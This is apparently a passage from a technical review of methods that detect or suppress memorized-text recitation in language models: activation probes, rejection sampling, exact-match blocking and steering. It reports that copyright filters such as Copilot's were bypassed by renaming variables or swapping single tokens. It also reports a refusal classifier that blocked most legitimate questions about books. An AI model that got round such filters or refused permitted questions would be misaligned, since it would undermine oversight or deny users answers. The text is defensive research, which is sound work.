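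Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring this. They trained a small transformer to label each generated token as memorized or not, using the Pythia model's last hidden states and statistics such as entropy. For Pythia 12B, the classifier labelled 80.8% of tokens correctly in 32-token continuations, but it labelled every token correctly in only 6.4% of the continuations. Most of these continuations came from passages the model had barely memorized, so the classifier rarely got every token right in thoroughly memorized passages. A warning system doesn't need every label to be right, but it does need a rule for turning uneven token scores into one decision.

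*ROM* (2026) detects overthinking, when a reasoning model continues to deliberate for longer than it needs to. Separate predictions for each token can be noisy near the point where overthinking begins, so the detector keeps a memory that it updates with every new token. It also uses attention to summarise all the hidden states so far, including those of the prompt. The detector has 19 to 23 million parameters, at most 0.25% of the size of the model it monitors. The same design could suit recitation, which also lasts for many tokens, but its accuracy on overthinking doesn't show how accurately it would detect recitation.

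### Stopping or sampling again

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop and show a refusal or a shortened answer. Stopping works at any of the three moments, but each false alarm deprives the user of a legitimate answer. The system can instead discard the draft and sample new ones until one passes the detector, which is known as **rejection sampling**. A third option is to change the activations and let the model continue.

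Patel and Wang (2024), in *Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering*, built a rejection-sampling filter around probes on a model's activations. They report that the filter reduced memorized completions, and that the probes detected recitation better than text classifiers in a wide range of tests on unfamiliar material while needing fewer training examples and parameters.

The probe's advantage over text classifiers makes sense, because a text classifier has to learn which passages a model is likely to have memorized and has little evidence for judging an unfamiliar poem. A probe could respond to a property that memorized poems and licences share inside the model, though that property might be high confidence.

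Rejection sampling works well when the model has other likely continuations. Suppose that 36% of a model's drafts recite a passage, roughly the risk of near-verbatim recitation in the *Great Gatsby* example. If the detector catches a random 88% of these drafts and wrongly rejects 1% of the others, about 6% of the accepted drafts will still recite the passage. The system needs about 1.5 drafts per answer on average.

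Rejecting flagged drafts and generating new ones works poorly if the model recites the passage in 999 of 1,000 drafts. A detector that always recognizes the passage would reject about 1,000 drafts before it accepted a different one. If the detector doesn't recognize the passage, it would accept the first draft. Trying again wouldn't help, because the same text after the same prompt produces the same activations and the same score. If the model always picks its most likely token, every draft is identical. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) similarly note in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that regenerating whole answers can leave the model with no output if it is too confident in a memorized string.

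Neither response distinguishes unwanted recitation from a quotation the user asked for. Chen and colleagues, who developed ParaPO, write that both come from the same memorization. A perfect detector would therefore raise an alarm whenever someone asks for the Gettysburg Address. Whether to act on the alarm depends on the request and the legal status of the text, and a memorization score measures neither.

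### Blocking exact matches

A system with access to the training data can prevent verbatim copying without a probe. Ippolito and colleagues' method, MemFree, checks each token before the model adds it to see whether it would complete a sequence of *n* tokens from the training data. If it would, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model generates a different one.

Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text at every step would be too slow. MemFree therefore uses a Bloom filter, a compact table that matches every sequence stored in it but occasionally also matches one that isn't. With *n* set to 10, a filter for the 800-gigabyte Pile takes up 1.6 gigabytes if it stores only repeated sequences, and 40.5 gigabytes if it stores all of them.

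For the stored sequences, this guarantee is stronger than any a probe can offer, but it covers only exact matches. Suppose a model is reciting a 50-token passage and MemFree blocks the token "and". The model writes "&" instead and then returns to the original wording. No ten-token sequence that includes the "&" occurs in the training data, so the model can copy the next nine tokens freely. If a substitution like this happens every ten tokens, 45 of the 50 tokens remain unchanged.

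Ippolito and colleagues saw this kind of output in tests on GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. MemFree made most recited continuations much less similar to the original, but some, many of them lists of numbers, stayed close to it with only a few changes. In 0.16% of the samples, blocking noticeably increased the similarity because it happened to push the model back towards the memorized text.

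GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. The filter stopped Copilot from completing a famous function for computing inverse square roots. When the prompt used French variable names, Copilot wrote essentially the same function with French names, which the filter didn't block. Even without such prompts, the filter missed copied code that contained small errors or changes in capitalization or spacing.

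An internal detector might catch such near-copies, since it doesn't compare strings, but the evidence that it works on altered wording is mixed. A system could also combine the two approaches, using exact matching to stop verbatim text and a probe to flag altered passages.

### How often an alarm is right

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common recitation is. If a share *r* of answers contains recitation, and the detector catches a share *h* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

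share of alarms that are right = r·h / ( r·h + (1 − r)·f )

Take a detector that catches 88% of recitations at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This is about as good as AttenMIA's best result, which was for the different task of membership inference. For a million answers, the formula gives:

| Answers that contain recitation | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
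| 1 in 10,000 | 88 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 200 | 4,400 | 9,950 | 31% |
| 1 in 10 | 88,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The last two rows are close to what Barmina and colleagues measured for everyday sentences and for the openings of training documents. The first row could apply to a chat service whose users almost always ask for new text. The same detector is therefore reliable for prompts that quote a document but nearly useless for automatically blocking output on ordinary requests. A system could set a lower threshold when a prompt looks like the opening of a known text, much as prefix debt makes generation more cautious there.

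If 1 in 10,000 answers contains recitation, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be right. When a detector raises no false alarms on *N* harmless answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/*N*. Showing that the rate is below 0.009% would therefore take more than 33,000 harmless answers with no false alarms. The accuracies for Llama 3.1 70B in ISACL's 30% split are consistent with a test set of 308 excerpts, about half of them safe. Even with no false alarms on the safe excerpts, the true rate could be as high as about 2%.

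A low share of correct alarms matters less if responding to an alarm takes little work. In the first row of the table, the detector flags about 10,000 of a million answers. The operator can then search the training corpus or a library of protected books for matches to only that 1% of the output, which can rule out most of the false alarms. This search won't find the 12% of recitations that the detector didn't flag.

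### False alarms in long answers

A detector that checks every token has many chances to make a mistake. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1% per token and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a 500-token answer is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

To keep this probability at 1%, the rate per token would have to be about 0.002%.

A common remedy is to require several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, two consecutive false alarms would occur in about 0.05% of 500-token answers, and three in about one answer in two million. This causes a short delay. If the detector recognises each recited token with 88% probability, it needs about four tokens on average to produce three consecutive alarms, and about 22 to produce ten. Waiting for three alarms is acceptable for a 50-token passage, particularly if the system already holds back the last few tokens.

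These calculations are too optimistic because a detector's errors are not independent. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, and attention carries information from one to the next. If a probe mistakes the beginning of a website disclaimer for memorized text, it will probably make the same mistake on the following words. In Slonski's probe, memorized speeches in the prompt also caused a false signal that lasted for a whole stretch of the new speech.

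The results for Pythia 12B also suggest that errors cluster. If each label independently had an 80.8% chance of being correct, about 0.1% of the 32-token continuations would have had every label correct, but 6.4% did. Some of this clustering probably arises because certain passages are harder to label than others, so errors concentrate in them.

When false alarms cluster, fewer answers contain one, but requiring several alarms in a row is less effective. Suppose the false-alarm rate is still 0.1% per token, but false alarms always come in runs of ten. A 500-token answer then has about a 5% chance of containing any, instead of 39%. Requiring three alarms in a row no longer helps, since every run is long enough to pass, so the rate stays at 5% per answer. That is about 100,000 times the rate expected under the same rule if false alarms were independent.

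Requiring eleven alarms in a row would remove these particular errors, but it would also miss short recitations such as phone numbers. Besides the error rate per token, an operator choosing a rule needs to know how many complete answers trigger the alarm under each one, measured on realistic use that includes templates, quotations and repeated text.

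## Steering the model away from recitation

Stopping the model or sampling a new draft both discard text. **Steering** instead changes the model's hidden states while it writes, so that it continues with different words. In the simplest version, someone adds the same vector to the hidden state of every token at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction in the space of hidden states and α is the strength of the push. Steering doesn't change the weights, so an operator can switch it off at any time, and the passage remains stored in the model.

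Adding the same steering vector at every token damages ordinary text, because most of its tokens aren't recited and need no correction. For example, a vector that makes "granted" less likely after "Permission is hereby" also shifts the hidden states when the model writes a recipe or adds two numbers. The later layers then receive inputs unlike those they received in training.

Zhang, Shang and Li measured part of this damage on a small language model from TinyMem, a benchmark for methods that suppress memorization. They applied the same correction either at every token or only where a probe's response passed a threshold. Both versions removed all measured memorization, but perplexity was 2.4 to 4.1 points lower with the threshold. In the hardest setting, perplexity was 66.9 with the threshold and 70.5 without it.

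### Slonski's suppression experiment

Slonski reused the memorization probes for Pythia 1B as steering directions. If ŵ is a probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, the intervention computes

h′ = h − α (h · ŵ)² ŵ

Squaring the component along ŵ concentrates the change on hidden states where that component is large. With α at 0.1, a component of 5 falls by 2.5, or half, while a component of 1 falls by only a tenth. But a square is never negative, so a component of −5 moves further from zero, to −7.5. A component of 20 would fall by 40, to −20, so the method depends on choosing α well.

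The best α can differ between layers and between types of activation, so there are too many combinations to try one by one. Slonski searched them with a custom genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidate settings, then recombines and alters them. The goal was to make the loss on memorized sequences as high as on new ones, without changing the loss on new ones.

On Slonski's curated samples, the best settings raised loss on memorized text to about the level of new text and hardly changed loss on new text. In Martin Luther King's speech, the model normally predicts "nation" with near certainty after "my four little children will one day live in a". After the intervention, its top choices were "house" (22%), "place" (11%), "world" (6%), "home" (5%) and "city" (4%), all of which fit the sentence.

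Slonski reported the same two losses that the search had optimised, and doesn't say whether the search and the final test used different sequences. Slonski measured loss on existing text, where the model always receives the correct earlier words. The study includes no test of text the model generates itself and no benchmark of its other abilities.

Repetition was harder to suppress. The same method raised the loss on repeated text from almost zero to about 3 but didn't remove the effect completely. It also raised the loss on other text somewhat, because ordinary text repeats names and common expressions.

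Slonski concludes that the probes identify features that help cause recitation, because changing those features changes the model's behaviour. Supporting that conclusion requires a comparison with other directions, since a random push of the same size might also disrupt the model's recitation of a speech.

### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (Suri, Anand and Bhaskar, 2025) provides something close to that comparison in a different model. It describes steering the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B with features from **sparse autoencoders**. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large fixed collection. Each vector belongs to one feature, and most features are zero for any given token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing. For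 example, one of Gemma's features responds to references to San Francisco.

In each of 100 runs, the researchers randomly picked a layer (9, 20 or 31), one of that layer's 131,072 features, and a strength between −100 and 100. They steered the model by adding the feature's vector, multiplied by the strength and by the feature's largest observed value. They then asked the model for the opening lines of 40 well-known books and scored it on the share of the real opening it reproduced, using the same kind of overlap as ROUGE-L.

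Recall fell considerably in all three layers once the strength exceeded 50 in either direction, and Suri and colleagues found no particular feature responsible. Their examples show that recall can fall simply because the model goes off topic or becomes incoherent. When they asked for the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book while steering the San Francisco feature, the model wrote about a chilly morning in that city. Steering a feature for distressing situations produced a string of disconnected words such as "things" and "pain".

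To measure how much steering reduced fluency, the model was tested on paraphrasing 50 news sentences. BERTScore and METEOR compare the paraphrases with reference sentences, with higher scores being better. The last column shows how improbable the output is under GPT-2.

| Layer steered | BERTScore | METEOR | Perplexity relative to no steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.42 | 33.61 | 1.00 |
| 31 | 50.29 | 21.93 | 1.79 |
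| 20 | 46.04 | 17.63 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 42.18 | 13.94 | 2.17 |

Steering later layers did less damage, but even at layer 31 perplexity rose by almost 80% on average. The averages include weak settings that hardly affected recall, so perplexity probably rises more at strengths above 50. Steering layer 31 left scores on tests of logic, dates and sarcasm near normal, while steering layers 9 and 20 at strengths above 50 reduced them considerably.

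A strong enough push in almost any direction can therefore stop recitation, so a drop in recitation is weak evidence that a direction is related to memorization. The evidence would be stronger if pushing along that direction stopped recitation while damaging other text much less than pushing along a random direction does.

*SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) scores each feature by the probability that it is more active on a random copyrighted text than on a random general one, so a feature equally active on both kinds of text scores about 0.5. It keeps the highest-scoring features and, during generation, sets any of them to zero if its value exceeds a threshold.

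SCOPE slightly lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 67.3% to 66.7% in Gemma 2 9B and from 63.5% to 63.1% in Llama 3 8B. The researchers report copying as a win rate, the probability that a method's output is less similar to the original text than a randomly chosen competitor's. This ranks the methods but doesn't show how much copied text remains. On news articles, SCOPE raised Gemma's win rate from 12.9% to 71.7%, compared with 64.5% for MemFree, the filter that blocks exact matches.

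The choice of features may not explain why SCOPE did so little damage. SCOPE only removes features that are already active, whereas Suri and colleagues added features that had nothing to do with the text. The score also compares copyrighted text with general text, rather than comparing text the model can recite with text it can't, so some of the chosen features may simply respond to news or fiction.

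### How Gated Subspace Steering works

**Gated Subspace Steering**, the method of Zhang, Shang and Li, separates two decisions that Slonski's formula combines. A probe direction u determines where to intervene, and a steering direction v determines how to change the hidden state. The two can differ, because the direction that best identifies a state need not be the one that most affects the next word. Before any threshold, the correction is

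change in h = −β (u · h) v

where β is the strength.

Calibration starts with the excess likelihood of each token, the target model's advantage over a less exposed reference model. Tokens with a positive value form the high-signal group and the rest form the background. For each high-signal token, the method records the hidden state h and a gradient g, the direction in which a small change to h would most increase the log-probability of the high-signal tokens. It multiplies each h by its g to get a table of numbers and adds up the tables:

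M = Σ h gᵀ

For small corrections, the log-probability of the high-signal tokens falls by about β uᵀMv. The method therefore chooses u and v to make uᵀMv large. Such a pair responds strongly at the tokens where moving along v would most reduce the probability of the memorized word.

That criterion alone would favour probes that respond strongly to everything. Suppose one probe typically gives 10 on high-signal tokens and 9 on the background, while another gives 4 and 1. The second separates the two groups much better, even though its responses are smaller. The method therefore scales every probe so that its average squared response on the background is about 1. After scaling, the two probes give about 1.1 and 4 on the high-signal tokens.

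A *singular value decomposition* then finds the best pair. It breaks a matrix down into pairs of directions and ranks the pairs by how strongly the matrix connects them. If C is the matrix of average squared background responses, with a small constant added for stability, and C = LLᵀ, the method computes

L⁻¹M = P S Qᵀ

Dividing by L applies the background scaling. The first column of P, converted back to the original scale, gives the probe u, and the first column of Q gives the steering direction v. Later columns give more pairs, but the main experiments use only the first pair.

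During generation, a gate applies the correction only if the response is large enough:

h′ = h − β (u · h) v if |u · h| > ε, and h′ = h otherwise

The threshold ε comes from responses on calibration text. If 10% of those responses exceed ε, the gate should open at about one token in ten on similar text. The reference model and gradients are no longer needed at this stage.

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers. Let u be (1, 0), v be (0.6, 0.8), ε be 2 and β be 0.5.

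- The state (3, 1) has a response of 3, so it passes the threshold. The correction is 0.5 × 3 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.9, 1.2), and the new state is (2.1, −0.2).
- The state (1, 4) has a response of 1, so it stays as it is. Without the gate, it would have become (0.7, 3.6).

The second state is longer than the first, but only the component along u counts.

The experiments on Pythia and Qwen2.5-7B use a different version of the method. It takes the difference between the matrices for high-signal and background tokens, leaves out the background scaling, and corrects only the part of the response above the threshold:

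h′ = h − β · max(u · h − ε, 0) · v / max(u · v, 0.001)

With β at 1, this moves the state (3, 1) to (2, −0.33), exactly on the threshold. With β at 10, a value used in several of the experiments, its response would go from 3 to −7. If u and v are nearly perpendicular, the division by 0.001 can also magnify the correction up to a thousandfold, so β alone is a poor guide to the size of the change. The proof of the best directions covers only the scaled version, and the results on these larger models don't test the scaling.

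### Suppression and its cost on Pythia

The main test measured how often Pythia models, given 32 tokens of a passage from the Pile, reproduced the next 40 exactly. On Pythia 6.9B, steering reduced the share of passages reproduced from 89.31% to 6.96%. It also raised perplexity on other text from 19.46 to 29.15, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 5.1% to 3.4%. The other methods in the table switch off neurons or weights associated with memorized text.

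| Method | Pythia 2.8B, recited | Perplexity | Pythia 6.9B, recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.87% | 21.75 | 89.31% | 19.46 |
| Gated Subspace Steering | 6.93% | 28.26 | 6.96% | 29.15 |
| Slim | 14.46% | 23.41 | 33.46% | 18.90 |
| Act | 14.46% | 24.43 | 30.30% | 18.34 |
| Dura | 6.93% | 35.49 | 14.65% | 23.34 |
| BalSub | 5.94% | 31.52 | 86.73% | 17.15 |

On the smaller model, steering offers a good tradeoff between suppression and perplexity among the methods that suppress recitation the most. On the larger model, Slim and Act removed about two-thirds of the recitation and slightly lowered perplexity. Steering removed much more but raised perplexity substantially, so neither approach is better in general.

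A mild disturbance at every token could explain much of this drop, because one wrong token ends an exact match. The same caveat applies to removing attention heads.

The scaled version, used on TinyMem's mathematical model, reduced reproduction from 34.55% to zero and barely changed accuracy, which went from 97.00% to 96.98%. On the language model, reproduction also fell to zero, but perplexity rose from 57.73 to 63.13. Several competing methods eliminated reproduction on the language model without raising perplexity.

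### One position or two

A single strong response may reflect something other than recitation, such as a correctly recalled fact, so the researchers tested a gate that opens only when the response passes the threshold at two positions in a row. The Qwen2.5-7B models in these tests had memorized their material during fine-tuning. For the domain tests, this was 150 documents per field, with eight copies of each. The personal records were 100 fictional sets of contact details mixed into math problems. A record counts as reproduced if the email address, phone number and account number all appear.

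| Model and material | Reproduced: no steering | One position | Two positions | Usefulness: no steering | One position | Two positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, Pile | 66.5% | 14.2% | 17.5% | perplexity 22.35 | 24.90 | 24.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math problems | 99.7% | 53.8% | 84.8% | accuracy 98.2% | 77.7% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, healthcare | 91.3% | 2.7% | 60.0% | perplexity 1.09 | 20.89 | 1.77 |
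| Qwen2.5-7B, finance | 93.3% | 5.4% | 56.4% | perplexity 1.10 | 22.50 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, research abstracts | 91.9% | 9.4% | 47.7% | perplexity 1.46 | 3.01 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, records with 3 copies | 77% | 1% | 35% | accuracy 61.0% | 22.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, records with 8 copies | 100% | 84% | 100% | accuracy 60.0% | 47.3% | 57.0% |

The rows require matches of different lengths, so they aren't comparable with one another. The two-position gate kept 94% of the suppression on Pythia and did less damage there, but it kept only about a third of the suppression on Qwen's math problems.

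With eight copies of each personal record, the two-position gate suppressed nothing but still lowered accuracy on math problems by 3 percentage points. The one-position gate left 84% of the records and every email address extractable. So the records that most need protection were the hardest to suppress. With one copy of each record, the unsteered model revealed no complete records, yet the one-position gate at the same strength lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 34.0%.

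The perplexities for healthcare and finance are puzzlingly low for control documents. A value of 1.09 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 92%, and new articles are hardly ever that predictable. The model may have memorized the controls too, in which case part of the rise to over 20 reflects suppressed memory rather than damage to ordinary text. The controls also aren't an independent test, because the researchers used them to compute the directions. A milder setting affected the controls much less. In healthcare, it reduced reproduction to 23.3% with a control perplexity of 2.02.

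### The gate as a detector

The gate also detects recitation, but not very selectively. On Pythia 2.8B, the one-position gate opened at least once in 96.9% of memorized sequences and 78.4% of ordinary ones. Requiring two positions reduced these shares to 89.4% and 49.7%, and requiring three reduced them to 85.2% and 31.5%. For Qwen on math problems, the one-position gate opened in every sequence, memorized or not. With two positions, the shares were 89.3% and 83.7%, so the gate hardly distinguished memorized solutions from new ones.

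The two-position rule did more than make the gate open less often. When the researchers raised the one-position gate's threshold on Pythia until both gates opened equally often, the two-position gate reduced reproduction by 49.0 percentage points and the one-position gate by 45.4. Both spoiled about 3.3% of the correct predictions on ordinary text.

In another test on Pythia 2.8B, the researchers allowed corrections only at positions they already knew were part of a verbatim passage. Compared with the normal gate, reproduction rose from 8.5% to 9.7%, but perplexity fell from 24.69 to 22.38. Most of the damage to ordinary text therefore seems to come from opening the gate outside verbatim passages. Real systems can't rely on knowing these positions in advance, but a more accurate probe could provide part of the benefit.

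### Near-copies and lost answers

Exact matching can make weak steering look better than it is. At a strength of 1 on Pythia 2.8B, exact reproduction fell from 53.5% to 24.8%, but the share of inexact outputs with very similar meaning rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some passages had apparently changed by only a few words. A strength of 30 reduced the two shares to 4.6% and 19.8%. In a separate test with a looser definition of similarity, exact copies fell from 46.1% to 8.9%, but approximate copies fell only from 42.2% to 34.1%.

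To compare methods fairly, Zhang, Shang and Li measured how much each could reduce recitation while keeping at least 90% of the model's normal performance. On math problems, steering reduced recitation by 33.5% in Llama 3.2 1B and 35.2% in Qwen3 0.6B, while the best alternative reduced it by about 25% in each. On dialogue, steering reduced it by 48.0% and 51.4%, but a method that retrains the model on preferred answers reduced it by 95.7% and 82.4%.

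Refusing to answer can reduce a model's usefulness even more than steering does. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on five old novels and trained a classifier on its layer-20 hidden states. If the classifier flags a prompt, the system refuses before the model writes anything. This reduced the study's measure of verbatim copying from 0.263 to 0.029, but it also blocked 84% of questions about events in the books, such as Jonathan Harker's first meeting with Dracula. The study treats detailed retellings as a copyright risk, and much of the over-blocking follows from the classifier's training examples, which labelled such questions as ones to block.

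The prompts in Suri and colleagues' experiment asked for the opening lines. *Pride and Prejudice* is out of copyright, so a perfect suppression score on it means the model failed to give a harmless answer.

### When removing the direction doesn't stop recall

Rupa and Andy removed their probe's direction from one layer of Pythia-70M, and the model kept reciting. This result seems to contradict Slonski's claim that the probe direction has a causal role.

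The two interventions differ in method as well as model. Rupa and Andy set the component along the direction to zero at one layer, and later layers partly rebuilt the signal. Slonski's intervention could change many layers at once and push a component well past zero. Its genetic algorithm also kept searching until recall fell, whereas Rupa and Andy didn't tune their intervention to reduce recall. Gated Subspace Steering works at a single layer, but it takes its steering direction from gradients, which measure the effect on the output. A direction chosen only to separate two groups of text isn't based on its effect on the next word.

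Rupa and Andy's method for erasing the memorization signal is called probe-geometry alignment. Applied to all six layers of Pythia-70M, it lowered the log-probability of memorized text by 3.25 nats per token, making each token about 26 times less likely. The model kept 88.6% of its ability to predict other text, measured by perplexity.

In the small model, probe-geometry alignment, which pulls hidden states together only along the probe's direction, suppressed recall much more efficiently than training that pulled the entire hidden states together. At its most efficient setting, the broader training suppressed 4.76 nats of recall but lost 0.532 nats on other text, a ratio of 9. The ratio for probe-geometry alignment was 59, or 27 with a different set of test texts. In Mistral-7B, the ratio for probe-geometry alignment was only 3.6, and there was no comparison with the broader training.

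Even so, the result doesn't show that recall depends on this direction. Training may have reduced recall through other changes to the weights. After recall fell, a probe could still read the signal, as its sign-corrected accuracy showed. The signal can also weaken while recall continues.

| Study | How it chose the direction | Layers | How it chose the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slonski, Pythia 1B | Weights of a memorization probe | Many, with separate strengths | Genetic search on loss |
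| Suri and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | Random autoencoder features | 9, 20 or 31 | Random, from −100 to 100 |
| Zhang, Shang and Li, Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B | Hidden states and gradients | 18 in the main test | Fixed, with a gate |
| Rupa and Andy, Pythia-70M | Weights of a leave-one-out probe | 4, where the gap was largest | Removal of the whole component |

It is unclear how specific the successful directions are to memorization. On TinyMem, Zhang, Shang and Li also computed directions from randomly chosen tokens instead of high-signal ones. These left between 18% and 31% of the memorized material reproducible, while the directions from high-signal tokens left none, so the choice of tokens matters in small models. The results on Gemma suggest that in a larger model, steering strongly in a random direction may be enough to suppress recitation.

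It is also unclear why steering had almost no effect on a record with eight copies. The model may have assigned the memorized words too much probability for the correction to overcome. The two-position gate may also miss memorized words that stand alone among predictable ones. In Qwen3 on math problems, 61% of the runs of positive excess likelihood were one token long, although the gate responds to hidden states and not directly to excess likelihood.

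A direct test would apply Slonski's probe direction, a gradient-based direction and several random directions to the same model, at the same layers and with the same gate. The experimenter would adjust the strength of each direction until all raised perplexity on ordinary text by the same amount, then compare how much the model still recites, including near-copies. If the random directions reduced recitation as much as the others, the suppression would not depend on a memorization signal.
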